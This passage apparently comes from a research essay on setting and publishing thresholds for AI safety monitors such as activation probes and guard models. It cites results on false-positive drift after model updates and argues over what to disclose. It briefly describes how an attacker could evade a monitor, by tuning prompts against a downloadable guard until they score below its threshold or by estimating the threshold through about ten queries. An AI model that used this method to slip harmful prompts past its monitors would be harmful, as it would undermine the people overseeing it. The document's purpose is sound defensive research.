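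A third complaint is that a fixed operating point soon goes out of date, and the evidence supports this for activation probes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes and their thresholds, which were set for a 1% FPR, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. Across 18 tests, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

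A threshold value is valid only for the model it was set on, so a paper should name the exact model version beside it. AUROC changes less when the model is updated, but a company that tracked only AUROC wouldn't have noticed that its monitor was flagging 15 times as many benign prompts. The rule that produced the threshold can be reused after the model changes. In all nine tests of the study's first phase, Shire and Kim brought the FPR back to its target by scoring the stored benign prompts with the new model and setting the threshold again. This requires a saved calibration set but no new labels.

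The last worry is that published thresholds may help attackers. They could help an attacker who can calculate the scores, for instance because the monitor is a guard model that anyone can download. The attacker could then rewrite a prompt on their own computer until its score fell below the threshold. But such an attacker could usually find the threshold anyway, by sending prompts to the service and noting which ones it blocks. If each prompt's score is near the middle of the remaining range, ten prompts would narrow the threshold from anywhere between 0 and 1 to a range about 0.001 wide.

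Arp and colleagues recommend testing security systems against attackers who know how they work, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. A monitor that fails once its threshold is public was already fragile. But secrecy can slow down a casual attacker, and a serious one could use a list of the harmful prompts that got through. An operator can reasonably withhold the live threshold, the scores of individual requests and the text of successful attacks. It can still publish the target, the threshold rule and the achieved rates. A research team whose monitor protects no live service has little reason to withhold the threshold.
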